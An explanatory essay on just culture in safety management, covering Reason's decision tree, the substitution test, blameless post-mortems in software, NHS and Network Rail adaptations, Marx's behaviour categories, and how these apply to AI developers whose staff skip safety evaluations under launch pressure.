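# Just culture: telling blameless error from culpable conduct, and what it means for AI developers

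## What is a just culture, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A just culture is an organisation's agreed way of deciding which unsafe acts deserve punishment and which call for support, coaching or a better system. An unsafe act is an error or rule violation that contributes, or could contribute, to an accident, such as when a mechanic leaves a bolt loose, a controller misreads a screen or a pilot skips a checklist. The idea took shape in aviation during the 1990s. Hospitals, railways and shipping companies have since adopted it, and software firms use a modified form. AI developers face the same question when an employee skips a safety test to release a product on time.

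A just culture is meant to avoid the failures of two simple policies, punishing every error and punishing nothing. If an airline disciplines every mechanic who makes an error, mechanics will still make errors, because threats don't stop people from forgetting things, but they will stop reporting them. The airline then won't hear about a loose bolt before it causes trouble. If the airline instead promises never to discipline anyone, a mechanic who signs for inspections he never did keeps his job, and his careful colleagues wonder why they should be careful.

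The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known description of a way between the two. Reason (1997), in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, defined a just culture as "an atmosphere of trust" in which the organisation encourages and even rewards people for giving safety information, and people know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In his larger account of safety culture, an organisation is safe largely because the people who run it know its current weaknesses. Much of that knowledge has to come from staff who report their own errors and near-misses, and staff report only if they trust the organisation not to use the report against them. Two specialists in aviation reporting whom Reason quotes warn that disciplining a single reporter could be enough to stop the reports.

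The strict policy has had respectable defenders. In the 1978 English case Alidair v Taylor, Lord Denning held that some jobs demand so much skill, and the smallest departure from the standard can have such serious results, that one failure justifies dismissal. Reason calls this a "hang them all" judgement. Every pilot and control-room operator will fall short at some time, so an employer who applied the rule consistently would have to dismiss them all. People also favour the strict policy for less principled reasons. Reason (2000) observes in *Human error* that blaming a person is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, and it suits managers to separate an individual's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility.

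Reason also considers a "no-blame" culture "neither feasible nor desirable". A small share of unsafe acts are egregious, such as sabotage, substance abuse or reckless disregard of procedures, and he thinks they warrant sanctions, sometimes severe ones. A blanket amnesty would have no credibility with the workforce and would offend natural justice. Front-line workers usually know who the "cowboys" are, and seeing them go unpunished every day is bad for morale. These workers are also the people a reckless colleague is most likely to injure.

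Reason thinks sanctions can show everyone where the boundary lies and remove a danger to colleagues. This case for punishment depends little on its power to teach. Summarising the psychology of reward and punishment at work, he concludes that punishment long after the act generally fails to improve behaviour and can cause resentment, which is a problem for any disciplinary process that takes weeks.

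Reason estimated from experience that "perhaps 90 per cent or more" of unsafe acts are blameless. His 2000 article gives a similar figure for quality lapses in aircraft maintenance, taken from a short piece by David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later trained in law. Neither figure is a count across industries, and the share must depend on who does the judging. But even if the true share were a good deal lower, a policy of punishing every unsafe act would still fall mostly on people who did not deserve it.

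### Errors, violations and two words from the law

To tell blameless error from culpable conduct, an organisation needs words for the different ways people go wrong. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes errors, which are unintentional, from violations, which are deliberate.

- A slip is an action that comes out differently from the one the person meant, like putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.
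- A lapse is a failure of memory, like driving away from the petrol station with the fuel cap still on the roof.
- A mistake is an action that goes to plan when the plan is wrong. Someone throws water on burning cooking oil because water puts out fires.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, usually with no wish to cause harm. A warehouse worker props open a fire door because the keypad is slow and there are forty boxes to move.

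The labels matter because the remedies differ. HSE advises that training will not eliminate slips and lapses, though better design makes them rarer. It considers training on good procedures the main protection against mistakes. Violations often result from unworkable rules, badly designed equipment or pressure from colleagues. HSE also warns that managers often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. This matters for any disciplinary hearing, because the worker was never taught the rule he seemed to break.

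Reason borrows two further terms from English law. Negligence means failing to foresee and avoid a harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided, as when a driver reverses out of a driveway without looking and hits a cyclist. Negligence doesn't depend on the person's state of mind. In Reason's own example, a man who sincerely believes a gun is unloaded points it at somebody and pulls the trigger. He is negligent if any reasonable person would have realised that it might be loaded.

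Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend knowing that a car may be coming the other way. Awareness of the risk is necessary but not sufficient, so a surgeon is not reckless merely for knowing that an operation may kill the patient. Whether a risk is justifiable depends on the social value of the activity and the probability of harm. The law has traditionally treated negligence as far less culpable than recklessness, and more as a civil matter than a criminal one.

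These legal terms only partly match the psychological ones. A slip may be innocent or may follow from negligence, and a violation may be reckless or the only way to get the job done. European aviation's own definition has this problem. The manifesto in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), an issue of the European air-traffic agency's safety magazine, protects front-line staff from punishment for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but excludes "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Every violation is wilful in the ordinary sense, and HSE regards most of them as well meant, so a literal reading would treat the worker with the fire door like a saboteur. EUROCONTROL can hardly intend that, since the same manifesto describes wilful misconduct as very rare. But a manager who had only the definition could read it either way, and Reason drew up his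 decision tree for cases like this.

### Judging when the ending is known

Whoever applies these words usually does so after something has gone wrong, and two habits of thought then distort the judgement.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Suppose two drivers on the same street each glance at their phones for two seconds, and one of them hits a child. Most people condemn that driver far more harshly, although both took the same risk. The bias also leads people to excuse careless acts that happen to end well. Reason points out that a successful action, meaning one that achieved its immediate aim, can still be negligent or reckless. An organisation that investigates shortcuts only after an injury gives everyone else the impression that the shortcuts are acceptable.

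Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it. It especially distorts findings of negligence, because the panel must judge what a reasonable person would have foreseen when it already knows what happened.

An incident at the online marketplace Etsy shows how strong the effect can be. In a post introducing its guide to such reviews, Etsy (2016) described an engineer who released a change to the site and caused a nine-minute outage. At the review he apologised and said he supposed he had not been paying attention. His colleagues were ready to write down "engineer error", but the person running the meeting asked him to go back to the time before the release and describe what happened next. As he did so, he showed the room the page of test results he had checked. He and most of the others there read it as showing no failed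 tests, but there were eight. The page used small italic type, with slashed zeros that looked much like eights. Anyone who had seen only the log, which showed that he released the change after eight tests failed, would have concluded that he was careless or worse.

### "Blameless" reviews in software

The meeting in that story was a blameless post-mortem, the software industry's written review of an incident that looks for causes in the system and does not seek to punish individuals. John Allspaw, then at Etsy, had explained the practice in 2012 on the company's engineering blog, in a post he later republished on his own site as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. An engineer whose actions contributed to an outage describes in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects followed, and what they expected and assumed. Allspaw's reason is practical. Engineers who expect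 a reprimand leave out the details, so managers know less about how people really do the work, and the hidden weakness remains and causes trouble for someone else.

The practice spread quickly. InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* (2014) looked at how Etsy, Chef and GitHub ran theirs, and a Microsoft training module, *Examine blameless retrospective*, repeats much of Allspaw's wording. The most widely read account is in Google's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Its chapter *Postmortem Culture* describes a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took to deal with it, its causes and the follow-up work. Writing one blamelessly means assuming that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. In an example Google gives, an engineer whose release took down a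 critical service for four minutes, and who reversed it at once, received two bonuses from his peers and applause at a company-wide meeting.

Google is only partly right to trace this blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, because the aviation schemes that Reason describes still allowed punishment for some conduct. In the 1990s the American regulator waived the penalty for a pilot who reported a violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days, but only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no finding against them in the previous five years. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, except for risks that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have taken. That exception is close to negligence. Software companies adopted the protection for people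 who report but put much less emphasis on the exceptions.

Allspaw uses both terms and does not think they conflict. Asked whether "blameless" means that everyone gets off the hook, he answers no, and then "Well, maybe." Accountability at Etsy meant explaining the failure fully and helping to prevent the next one. He relies on front-line engineers to say where the line lies between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour, but gives no procedure for someone who has crossed it. The gap is visible in a passage he quotes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says accidents happen because people believe that the bad event is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the result they want is well worth the risk. Someone with either of the first two beliefs has made an error, but someone with the third has knowingly taken a risk. Reviewers who assume good intentions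 can explain why the risk looked worth taking without asking whether it was justifiable, which a just culture also requires them to ask.

The distinction between blameless error and culpable conduct hardly matters for most outages, because engineers find out within minutes, they can usually reverse the change, and few of the people involved meant to break a rule. But practitioners still run into the limits of a blameless approach. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, an essay by a software engineer, considers someone who clicked past three warnings before a destructive command. The essay treats this as probably poor judgement, unless every example in the documentation included the option that turns the warnings off.

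### What AI developers test, and when

Skipping a safety step at an AI company is often closer to the case of the three warnings than to the misread eight. The step is usually a safety evaluation, which tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before or after release. Evaluators may check, for instance, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it will break into a computer system it has no permission to enter. A safety framework is the developer's published set of rules on which evaluations and safeguards a model needs before the developer trains it further or releases it. It typically names levels of dangerous capability and lists the protections required once a model reaches them.

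Arrangements differ between companies, but the developer's own staff generally run most of the evaluations, sometimes with outside testers or a government institute that has early access to the model. They report the results to a senior executive or an internal committee, who decides whether to release the model. So the decision is usually made by people who are also responsible for the launch, with advice from those who know most about the tests.

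An evaluation can be missed in several of the ways already described. Someone forgets to start one of the tests, which is a lapse. Someone wrongly believes that results from an earlier version of the model still apply, which is a mistake. Or a team that knows the rule decides that the launch cannot wait, which is a violation unless someone with the authority has recorded a waiver, a decision that the team may omit or postpone the step. From outside, each case looks like a model released with a test result missing. If no harm follows, outcome bias makes people unlikely to ask which it was.

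Launch dates put pressure on evaluations because evaluators need a model close to its final form, so much of their work falls between the end of training and the release. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, they have less time. A worrying result adds to the pressure, since the developer may have to add safeguards and test again. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, observes that when a project runs late, people often make up the time by cutting safety margins. It cites the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost in 1968 after the US Navy had cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner, though the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

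Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI development: talk of a race, rapid release cycles, internal targets that reward shipping, and safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch. They base this on a comparison with earlier disasters, which identifies a hazard but doesn't show how often staff at any particular company give in to these pressures. The conditions still matter for assigning blame, because an engineer who drops a test under them is responding to a schedule and rewards that someone more senior chose.

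## How does Reason's decision tree judge an unsafe act?

Reason's decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions about a single unsafe act. A manager or panel works through the questions in order and arrives at one of nine end points, with sabotage at one edge and blameless error at the other. Reason published it in 1997 in the chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture*, which also contains his definition of a just culture, and he describes it as a sketch of "the bare essentials".

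Reason assumes the act has contributed to an accident, or to a serious incident in which people narrowly avoided a bad outcome. Anyone using the tree therefore knows the outcome, which exposes them to outcome bias and hindsight bias. A large accident usually involves several unsafe acts, often by different people at different times, and Reason wants each one judged separately.

Reason's decision tree draws on criminal law, in which most crimes require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. Reason is mostly concerned with conduct that is not criminal, but he keeps the mental element as his guideline, so the early questions are about what the person intended and knew at the time. No question is about the amount of harm, so an error that killed thirty people is judged the same way as one that killed nobody.

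### The questions and the nine end points

The table runs from the most culpable end point to the least.

| End point | Answers that lead to it | Reason's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, malevolent damage, suicide | The person intended the action and also the harm | Unacceptable |
| Substance abuse without mitigation | The person did not intend the harm, but had taken an unauthorised substance with no medical reason | Unacceptable |
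| Substance abuse with mitigation | The same, but the person had a medical condition | Grey area |
| Possible reckless violation | No substance; the person knowingly broke a safe procedure that was available, workable, intelligible and correct | Grey area |
| System-induced violation | The person knowingly broke a procedure that fell short on one of those points | Grey area |
| Possible negligent error | No knowing violation; the act fails the substitution test; training, selection and experience were adequate | Grey area |
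| System-induced error | The act fails the substitution test, but training, selection or experience was deficient | Blameless |
| Blameless error, with corrective training or counselling | The act passes the substitution test; the person has a history of unsafe acts | Blameless |
| Blameless error | The act passes the substitution test; no such history | Blameless |

Someone who intended both the action and the harm has probably committed a crime, and Reason doubts that an organisation can deal with that internally. Everyone else, including people who slipped, forgot, planned badly or broke a rule, goes on to the question about substances.

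Reason treats drink and drugs severely because people usually take them by choice, but he allows for medical conditions. His example is a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi. The co-pilot misheard the controller's "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the unusually high airfield. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground little more than 200 feet below, and the captain acted promptly and saved the aircraft. The co-pilot had picked up a large tapeworm on holiday in India and was treating himself with unauthorised drugs that can cause drowsiness and nausea. Reason dates the event to 1975, but it happened on 3 September 1974, according to the official record, *14/1975 Boeing 747-136, G-AWNJ, 3 September 1974* (2014).

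Reason classes the co-pilot's conduct as substance abuse with mitigation, which he finds reprehensible, though less so than taking drugs for pleasure. The case also shows a weakness in the order of the questions. Healthy pilots mishear numbers over the radio too, but a manager who answers "yes" to the question about drugs never reaches the substitution test, and so never asks whether the drugs made any difference. Reason's own rule of judging one act at a time would give a better result here. Flying while taking the drugs and mishearing the controller are separate unsafe acts, and the co-pilot may be far more to blame for the first.

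The question about violations changes slightly with the kind of error. For a mistake, the manager asks whether the person knowingly broke a safe operating procedure while carrying out the plan. For a slip or lapse, the manager asks what the person was doing when it happened. If a forklift driver pulls the wrong lever while driving well over the site speed limit, Reason considers the slip more culpable, because the driver should have realised that speeding makes errors more likely and their consequences worse.

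When someone knowingly breaks a procedure, the result depends on the quality of the procedure. The warehouse worker who props open the fire door meant to do it, didn't want a fire, was sober and knew the rule. If a slow keypad and forty boxes to move made the rule unworkable, his act is a system-induced violation. Reason calls such violations "necessary" because the person could not otherwise have got the job done. If the rule was workable, his act is a possible reckless violation. The judgement therefore depends almost entirely on whether the rule counts as workable, and a manager who has never carried the boxes may well see that differently from someone who has.

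The word "possible" matters too, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a worker can know a rule without knowing the risk behind it. The worker may believe the door is kept shut to stop theft. The tree contains no question about what risk he saw, so someone must still find that out before calling him reckless.

### Where the line falls

Reason draws one firm line, between substance abuse without mitigation and substance abuse with it. He considers sabotage and the dangerous, unmitigated use of drink or drugs wholly unacceptable, and thinks they should bring very severe sanctions, possibly from a court rather than the employer. He sees the outcomes from mitigated substance abuse to possible negligent error as a grey area that calls for careful judgement. He regards the remaining outcomes as blameless unless there are aggravating factors, which he doesn't list.

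Possible reckless violations seem out of place in the grey area, since elsewhere in the chapter Reason says that reckless disregard of procedures deserves punishment. Presumably they leave the grey area once someone establishes the recklessness. The placement of system-induced violations is harder to explain. Reason writes that in these cases the problem lies more with the system than with the individual, yet he places them on the more culpable side of possible negligent error. He grants that something like the substitution test should play a part in judging them, and marks this on the chart with a dotted arrow, but he doesn't work out how it would apply.

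Reason's best-known estimate, that "perhaps 90 per cent or more" of unsafe acts are blameless, refers to the last three rows of the table. Taken literally, it leaves a tenth or less for all sabotage, drug use, negligence and knowing rule-breaking, including the rule-breaking that bad procedures forced on people. That seems low for any workplace where shortcuts are routine, and Reason may have been counting these system-induced violations as blameless too. The figure is a judgement from experience rather than a count, so it is unsuitable as a target or as a check on whether a particular panel is too harsh.

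### The substitution test

Reason took the substitution test from Neil Johnston, who proposed it in a 1995 article on blame and punishment. Johnston imagines replacing the person with someone in the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. He then asks whether the replacement would have been likely to behave any differently, given how events unfolded and how the people involved perceived them at the time. If not, he thinks blame only hides faults in the system and falls on one of the victims.

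The part about how people perceived events at the time guards against hindsight. The Etsy engineer who misread the page of test results passes easily, because most colleagues who looked at the same page misread it in the same way. Without that safeguard, a panel might compare the engineer with an imagined colleague who already knew about the eight failed tests.

Reason also asks the person's real peers whether, given the circumstances at the time, they could be sure they would not have committed the same or a similar unsafe act. If they probably couldn't, blame is again inappropriate. This question is more generous than Johnston's, since a peer who merely doubts himself has answered in the person's favour. It is also harder to answer carelessly, because peers have to think about their own work rather than an imaginary stranger's.

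Reason words the test a third way in the decision tree. A "jury" of peers considers whether a well-motivated, equally competent and comparably qualified person *could* make, or has made, the same kind of error in the same or very similar circumstances. If so, the error is probably blameless.

Asking what a substitute would have done can give the opposite verdict from asking what he could have done. Imagine that competent railway signallers set the wrong route once in every 10,000 attempts, and that one of them has just done it. He fails by Johnston's question, because a colleague in his place would almost certainly have set the right route, but he passes by the jury's, because any signaller could make this error, and over the years several probably have. The two questions give the same verdict when something in the situation misleads nearly everyone, as the page at Etsy did. They give different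 verdicts on slips and lapses, which are rare on any one occasion even though everybody makes them eventually.

Reason recommends the test as in keeping with the principle that the best people can make the worst errors, and "could" fits that principle much better. But a competent person could make almost any error, so a jury that took the word literally would acquit nearly everyone. "Has made" may be the most useful wording in Reason's version, because an organisation can check it. If its incident reports show that other competent people have made the same error, the jury has some evidence and doesn't need to rely on imagination.

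Reason doesn't explain how to choose the jury. Peers know better than managers how people really do the job and whether anyone could follow the procedure. But they may be the person's friends, or take the same shortcut themselves and see nothing wrong with it. In a list of questions for managers at the end of the chapter, Reason asks who decides on disciplinary action, whether the "defendant's" peers and union representatives take part, and whether there is an internal appeal. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks the choice of judge matters more than the wording of the questions.

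### Failing the test without being to blame

If a person fails the substitution test, the next question is whether the organisation had selected, trained and prepared them properly, so failing the test doesn't by itself make them culpable. Reason's example is the technician whose wiring led to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. On 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another standing in a cutting south of the station, and then struck a third. Hidden (1989), in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, counted 35 dead and nearly 500 injured.

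The signal behind the standing train should have turned red, but one old wire prevented it. The wire was in a relay room, where electrical switches control the signals, and should have been disconnected at both ends during earlier work. One end was still attached, and the loose end was touching metal. Current leaked through the wire into the signal circuit, so a train on that stretch of track no longer affected the signal.

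Reason thinks the technician fails the substitution test, because a properly trained colleague would have done the work differently. The technician was largely self-taught and had picked up bad working practices without adequate training or supervision. But this lack of training is also the answer to the next question, and it makes the act a system-induced error, for which Reason considers him largely blameless. Reason reports that the inquiry found him hardworking and highly motivated to do a good job.

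The example also makes clear that Reason means the substitute to be properly trained. Johnston specifies someone with comparable experience, so a panel could reasonably have imagined another self-taught, unsupervised technician. That substitute would probably have left the wire in place too, so the technician would have passed the test and the panel would have recorded a blameless error without reaching the question about training. With a properly trained substitute, the panel would still find the technician largely blameless, but it would also see what the railway needed to fix.

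The technician is only one of the people at Clapham whose actions would need to go through the decision tree. Hidden called the testing of the new wiring "the last defence" and gave it a separate chapter, and whoever should have carried out those tests would need to be judged separately.

The last question in the tree, about a history of unsafe acts, applies only to people who have passed the substitution test. Reason notes that some people are consistently more absent-minded than others, and that this has nothing to do with ability or intelligence. Previous slips don't necessarily make someone more to blame for the latest one, but they do suggest that the person needs extra training or a different job, because absent-mindedness is an unhelpful trait in a pilot.

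### What punishment can achieve

Reason leaves the choice of sanctions to each organisation, but he summarises what psychologists know about reward and punishment at work, in a form he admits is very simplified. Immediate rewards improve behaviour. Delayed rewards and immediate punishments have doubtful effects because opposing forces are at work. Only delayed punishment has clearly negative effects, and the resentment it causes spreads to others who think they could be next.

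The evidence for this is thin. Reason notes that much of the research was on white rats and is not especially relevant, and the only work he cites for his summary is a 1995 article about people who make less effort when they work in groups. If he is right, though, an employer who uses the tree carefully shouldn't expect punishment to improve anyone, because investigating, checking training records and asking peers all take time.

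Reason's case for punishing the few therefore has to rest on its effects on everyone else, including persuading the workforce that the organisation is fair. He writes, "Severe sanctions for the few can protect the innocence of the many." The argument works best for dismissal, which removes a dangerous person from among his colleagues. A fine or a written warning leaves him in the same job, perhaps with a grievance.

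The argument also doesn't fully fit the tree. Reason most wants to see "cowboys" and habitual rule-benders punished, but the question about history comes up only for people who made an error and passed the substitution test. Someone who knowingly breaks a good procedure never reaches that question, so a first offender and someone on their twentieth offence both end up at "possible reckless violation". A sensible panel would consider the person's record anyway, but Reason's chart doesn't prompt them to.

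### The hospital versions

Britain's National Patient Safety Agency adapted the tree for hospitals in the early 2000s as the Incident Decision Tree, to help managers decide on their initial action after an incident. Patient Safety Learning's *The Incident Decision Tree* explains that the most common response to a serious incident was to suspend the clinicians involved during the investigation, in the belief that this protected patients. The agency wanted to change this practice, since research traced most incidents to failures in the system. Alexandria Patient Safety Alliance's *The Incident Decision Tree*, which describes a simplified version in Arabic, recommends using the tool as soon as possible, while the facts are fresh.

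The English health service replaced it in 2018 with NHS England's *A just culture guide*, which credits both Reason and the older tool. Its five tests cover deliberate harm, health, foresight, substitution and mitigating circumstances. NHS England tells managers to use the guide only when they already suspect that one person needs support or management to work safely, and to keep it out of the safety investigation, because decisions about blame can get in the way of learning.

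The 2018 guide rearranges parts of Reason's tree, which changes who gets judged. In the foresight test, managers ask whether an agreed protocol existed, whether it was workable and in routine use, and whether the person knowingly departed from it. If any answer is no, the assessment ends and the guide advises that action against the individual is unlikely to be appropriate. Only people who knowingly departed from a working protocol go on to the substitution test, whereas Reason applies that test to people who did *not* knowingly break a rule. The guide therefore has no equivalent of Reason's possible negligent error, because someone who made an honest mistake leaves at the foresight test even if no competent colleague would have made it.

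The guide is also more lenient toward people like the Clapham technician. It adds two questions to the substitution test: whether the person missed training that peers received, and whether senior colleagues failed to supervise. A "yes" to either counts the same as finding that peers would have behaved the same way. The technician's lack of training would therefore be considered during the test, rather than only after he had failed it.

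NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) has replaced this guide, as AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents* and Social Partnership Forum's *Creating just and learning culture* confirm. The change is easy to miss because NHS England's page for the old guide was still online in June 2026, with no notice of the newer tool.

The new tool has stricter conditions for use. Managers may use it only after a review of the wider system has begun and has raised concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. A patient safety specialist and someone from the workforce team must use it together. They start with three questions from Dekker's work: who has been hurt, what do those people need, and whose responsibility is it to meet that need?

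The substitution test now comes first. If comparable colleagues would have acted in the same way, the managers return to reviewing the system, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If colleagues would have acted differently, or nobody is sure, the managers look at training, supervision and background, including differences in how organisations or countries train their staff. They then consider protocols, recklessness and intent, health, and mitigating circumstances, in that order. Reason's tree starts with the possibility of a guilty mind and moves towards innocence, whereas managers using the 2025 tool start with the circumstances and consider guilt only when these have failed to explain the act.

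The order of the tests is more lenient than Reason's, but the wording is not. NHS England asks whether colleagues *would* have acted in the same way, and for a rare slip the answer is usually no. Suppose a well-trained radiographer, once in her career, labels a left knee as a right knee. Her colleagues would have labelled it correctly. Her training and supervision were in order, the protocol was workable, she was neither reckless nor ill, and nothing unusual was going on. A strict reading of the tool leads to "appropriate management", which can mean extra training or disciplinary action. Under the 2018 guide she would have exited the process at the foresight test, because she didn't knowingly depart from the protocol. Peers applying Reason's substitution test would have excused her, because any radiographer could make the same mistake. In practice, the tool's entry conditions should exclude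 most such cases, since a single slip rarely raises concerns about conduct.

Both NHS tools also largely stop treating drink and drug use as grounds for blame, whereas Reason places unmitigated substance abuse next to sabotage. The 2018 guide refers managers to the organisation's substance abuse policy and calls for a wider investigation into whether anyone could have recognised the problem earlier. In the 2025 tool, substance use and illness both lead to the guidance on health at work. That guidance would easily cover the Nairobi co-pilot, although an employer could still use the earlier question about recklessness to act against someone drunk on duty.

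### Network Rail's four tests

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's tracks and signals, used a flowchart derived from the tree. Parlett (2013), in *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart*, explains the flowchart's four tests for sorting unsafe acts: deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. Unlike NHS England, Network Rail made the flowchart part of the accident investigation. After reviewing the evidence, investigators apply it to every unsafe act they identify.

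Network Rail's deliberate harm test is broader than Reason's question about intended consequences. It asks whether a deliberate action was well intentioned, and it puts "reckless contravention for personal benefit" in the same box as sabotage. Parlett's examples are people who cut corners to go home early or get a longer break, or who enjoy breaking rules. Reason would have left many of these cases in his grey area. Network Rail treats deliberately breaking a clear and workable rule for a better motive as a "contravention", a separate category with its own consequences.

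Parlett is also more practical than Reason about what counts as a good procedure. He treats a procedure as unclear if staff could read it only on the company intranet and had no computer near the work, and as unworkable if it was accurate but too laborious to apply routinely. Investigators have to check the quality of the person's training, not just look for a certificate. If they don't believe someone's account of his motives, they judge those motives on the balance of probability.

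Network Rail's treatment of personal history partly fixes the weakness in Reason's chart. Investigators look for a history of breaking procedures, whereas Reason asks about unsafe acts in general. They also distinguish between a person who keeps breaking rules and a place or team where everyone breaks this particular rule, perhaps because managers ignore it. The two cases have different end points and consequences.

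Each end point has recommended actions for the individual and for their manager, and the investigators must record two separate actions. In Parlett's example, a person working alone has gone near the line without a valid safe system of work. The section manager must decide what to do about the worker, and the section manager's own boss must consider what to do about the section manager. Reason's tree can be applied to a manager's unsafe act, but only if somebody thinks to do so.

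### Would, could and reasonable

Later versions of the tree still differ on whether to ask what a peer *would* do or *could* do, apparently without anyone remarking on it. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, keeps all nine of Reason's end points in slightly different words and asks whether a person with similar education and experience *could* act in a similar way. NHS England asks what comparable staff *would* do. Parlett asks what a "reasonable" peer acting sensibly would have done, which is close to the legal test for negligence. This is the hardest of the three standards to meet, because real colleagues are sometimes tired and unreasonable.

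The University of Maryland Medical System, an American hospital group, also compares the person with a reasonable peer. Its algorithm, UMMS (2020), combines questions from Reason's tree and the Incident Decision Tree with David Marx's categories. It fills the gap Reason left at "possible reckless violation" by requiring managers to ask directly whether the person consciously disregarded a risk they understood to be substantial and unjustifiable. If so, managers consider corrective action. If the person chose the behaviour but wrongly believed the risk was low or justified, managers coach them instead, a response that has no separate place in Reason's tree.

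## How does Marx's algorithm sort error, risk-taking and recklessness?

The Maryland hospitals added a question from David Marx to Reason's tree, namely whether the person consciously disregarded a risk they understood. Marx's method sorts conduct by what the person chose to do and what danger they saw in it. He has revised his categories since 2001, and the most important change concerns people who break a rule and see no harm in it.

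### From four "evils" to five behaviours

Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, wrote for hospital executives preparing to introduce a reporting system for transfusion errors. He described "four evils" that people commonly blame: human error, negligence, recklessness and the knowing violation of a rule. He defined human error as conduct that inadvertently causes, or could cause, a bad result, where people generally agree that the person should have acted differently. Negligence and recklessness kept their legal meanings. A knowing violation meant only that the person knew the rule and chose to break it, whether or not any danger followed.

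These categories overlap, and Marx's example of a new phlebotomist (a person who draws blood) falls into three of them. She checks a patient's armband and takes her samples. The bright lights annoy the patient, so the phlebotomist turns them off quickly and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, though she knows the rule is to label them at the bedside. A nurse puts an unlabelled tube down nearby, and the phlebotomist mistakes it for one of her own and writes her patient's name on it. The laboratory types the wrong blood, and the patient has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx finds human error, negligence and a knowing violation, but no recklessness, because the phlebotomist saw no significant risk in labelling tubes at the station.

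Marx compares the phlebotomist with a technologist who needs a second person to check a unit of blood before she issues it. The only person available is a supervisor she dislikes, so she forges a colleague's initials. The blood is correct and nobody is hurt. Marx still considers the technologist more culpable. Both women knowingly broke a rule, and only the phlebotomist harmed a patient, so the difference is that the technologist knew she was taking a risk.

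By 2007, when he was interviewed for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx had replaced the four evils with three behaviours: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. He had dropped negligence and knowing violations as separate categories. A doctor who writes 100 mg when he means 10 mg, whom the 2001 version called negligent, has now made a human error. The phlebotomist's shortcut becomes at-risk behaviour, a term Marx had used in passing at the end of the 2001 primer. Each behaviour also acquired its own response. Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety's *Just Culture* (2019), a set of training slides based on his firm's curriculum, tells managers to console people who err, coach those who take a risk they don't recognise, and punish the reckless.

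Marx's 2019 restatement has five behaviours. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), he added "knowledge", which means knowingly causing harm, and "purpose", which means setting out to cause it. He thinks the first is sometimes justified, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a life, but the second never is. These additions gave sabotage its own category, as it has in Reason's tree.

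Marx's levels of culpability come from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that American lawyers published in 1962. His undated workshop summary, *Framework for Addressing Medical Errors*, lists them as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The lasting change is that at-risk behaviour has replaced negligence. Calling someone negligent means that they should have seen the risk, whereas "at-risk" means only that they didn't see it or thought it justified.

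### Three drivers at the same speed

The definitions below use the wording of the 2019 version.

| Behaviour | Definition | Response to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | "unintended conduct, where the actor should have done other than what they did" | Console |
| At-risk behaviour | "a choice where risk is not recognized or is mistakenly believed to be justified" | Coach |
| Reckless behaviour | "conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | Sanction |

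In the PSNet interview, Marx explains error with a driver who notices that he is going faster than he meant to. Because he never chose to speed, lecturing him about the limit would not help. The Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety also uses speeding to explain the next category, at-risk behaviour, which Marx calls "drift". It asks trainees how often they drive more than 5 mph over the limit on the interstate and what happened the last time they did. For most people nothing happened, which is why they keep doing it. These drivers know their speed and choose it, but believe they are safe.

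In the interview, Marx's example of a reckless driver is a drunk driver, but he also says that speeding becomes reckless at some point, and that societies partly decide where. In the earlier primer, he asked readers to compare how they feel about someone weaving between lanes and about ordinary speeders. Both drivers break traffic law, but people react far more strongly to the one weaving because they think he knows the danger.

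Suppose all three drivers pass a speed camera at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. The photographs show the same speed, so anyone sorting the drivers has to find out what each was thinking.

### Why the response ignores the harm

Marx told PSNet that a reckless person should face the same action whether or not they cause harm, because they answer for the risk they chose to take. He considers the organisation responsible for harm to a patient and the surgeon responsible for the quality of their own choices.

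Marx has two main reasons. First, people control their choices but not when they will make an error, so a policy that punishes outcomes mostly punishes people for bad luck. Second, punishment can deter only someone who was making a choice.

Marx illustrates the alternative with a Texas hospital's points scheme, which scored each medication error by its type, the way the nurse gave the drug, the class of drug and the result. More than 55 points could get a nurse dismissed. A patient's death scored 70, so any fatal error passed the threshold whatever the nurse had done. On the ranges Marx reports, a single harmless error could score at most 22, even if the nurse was drunk.

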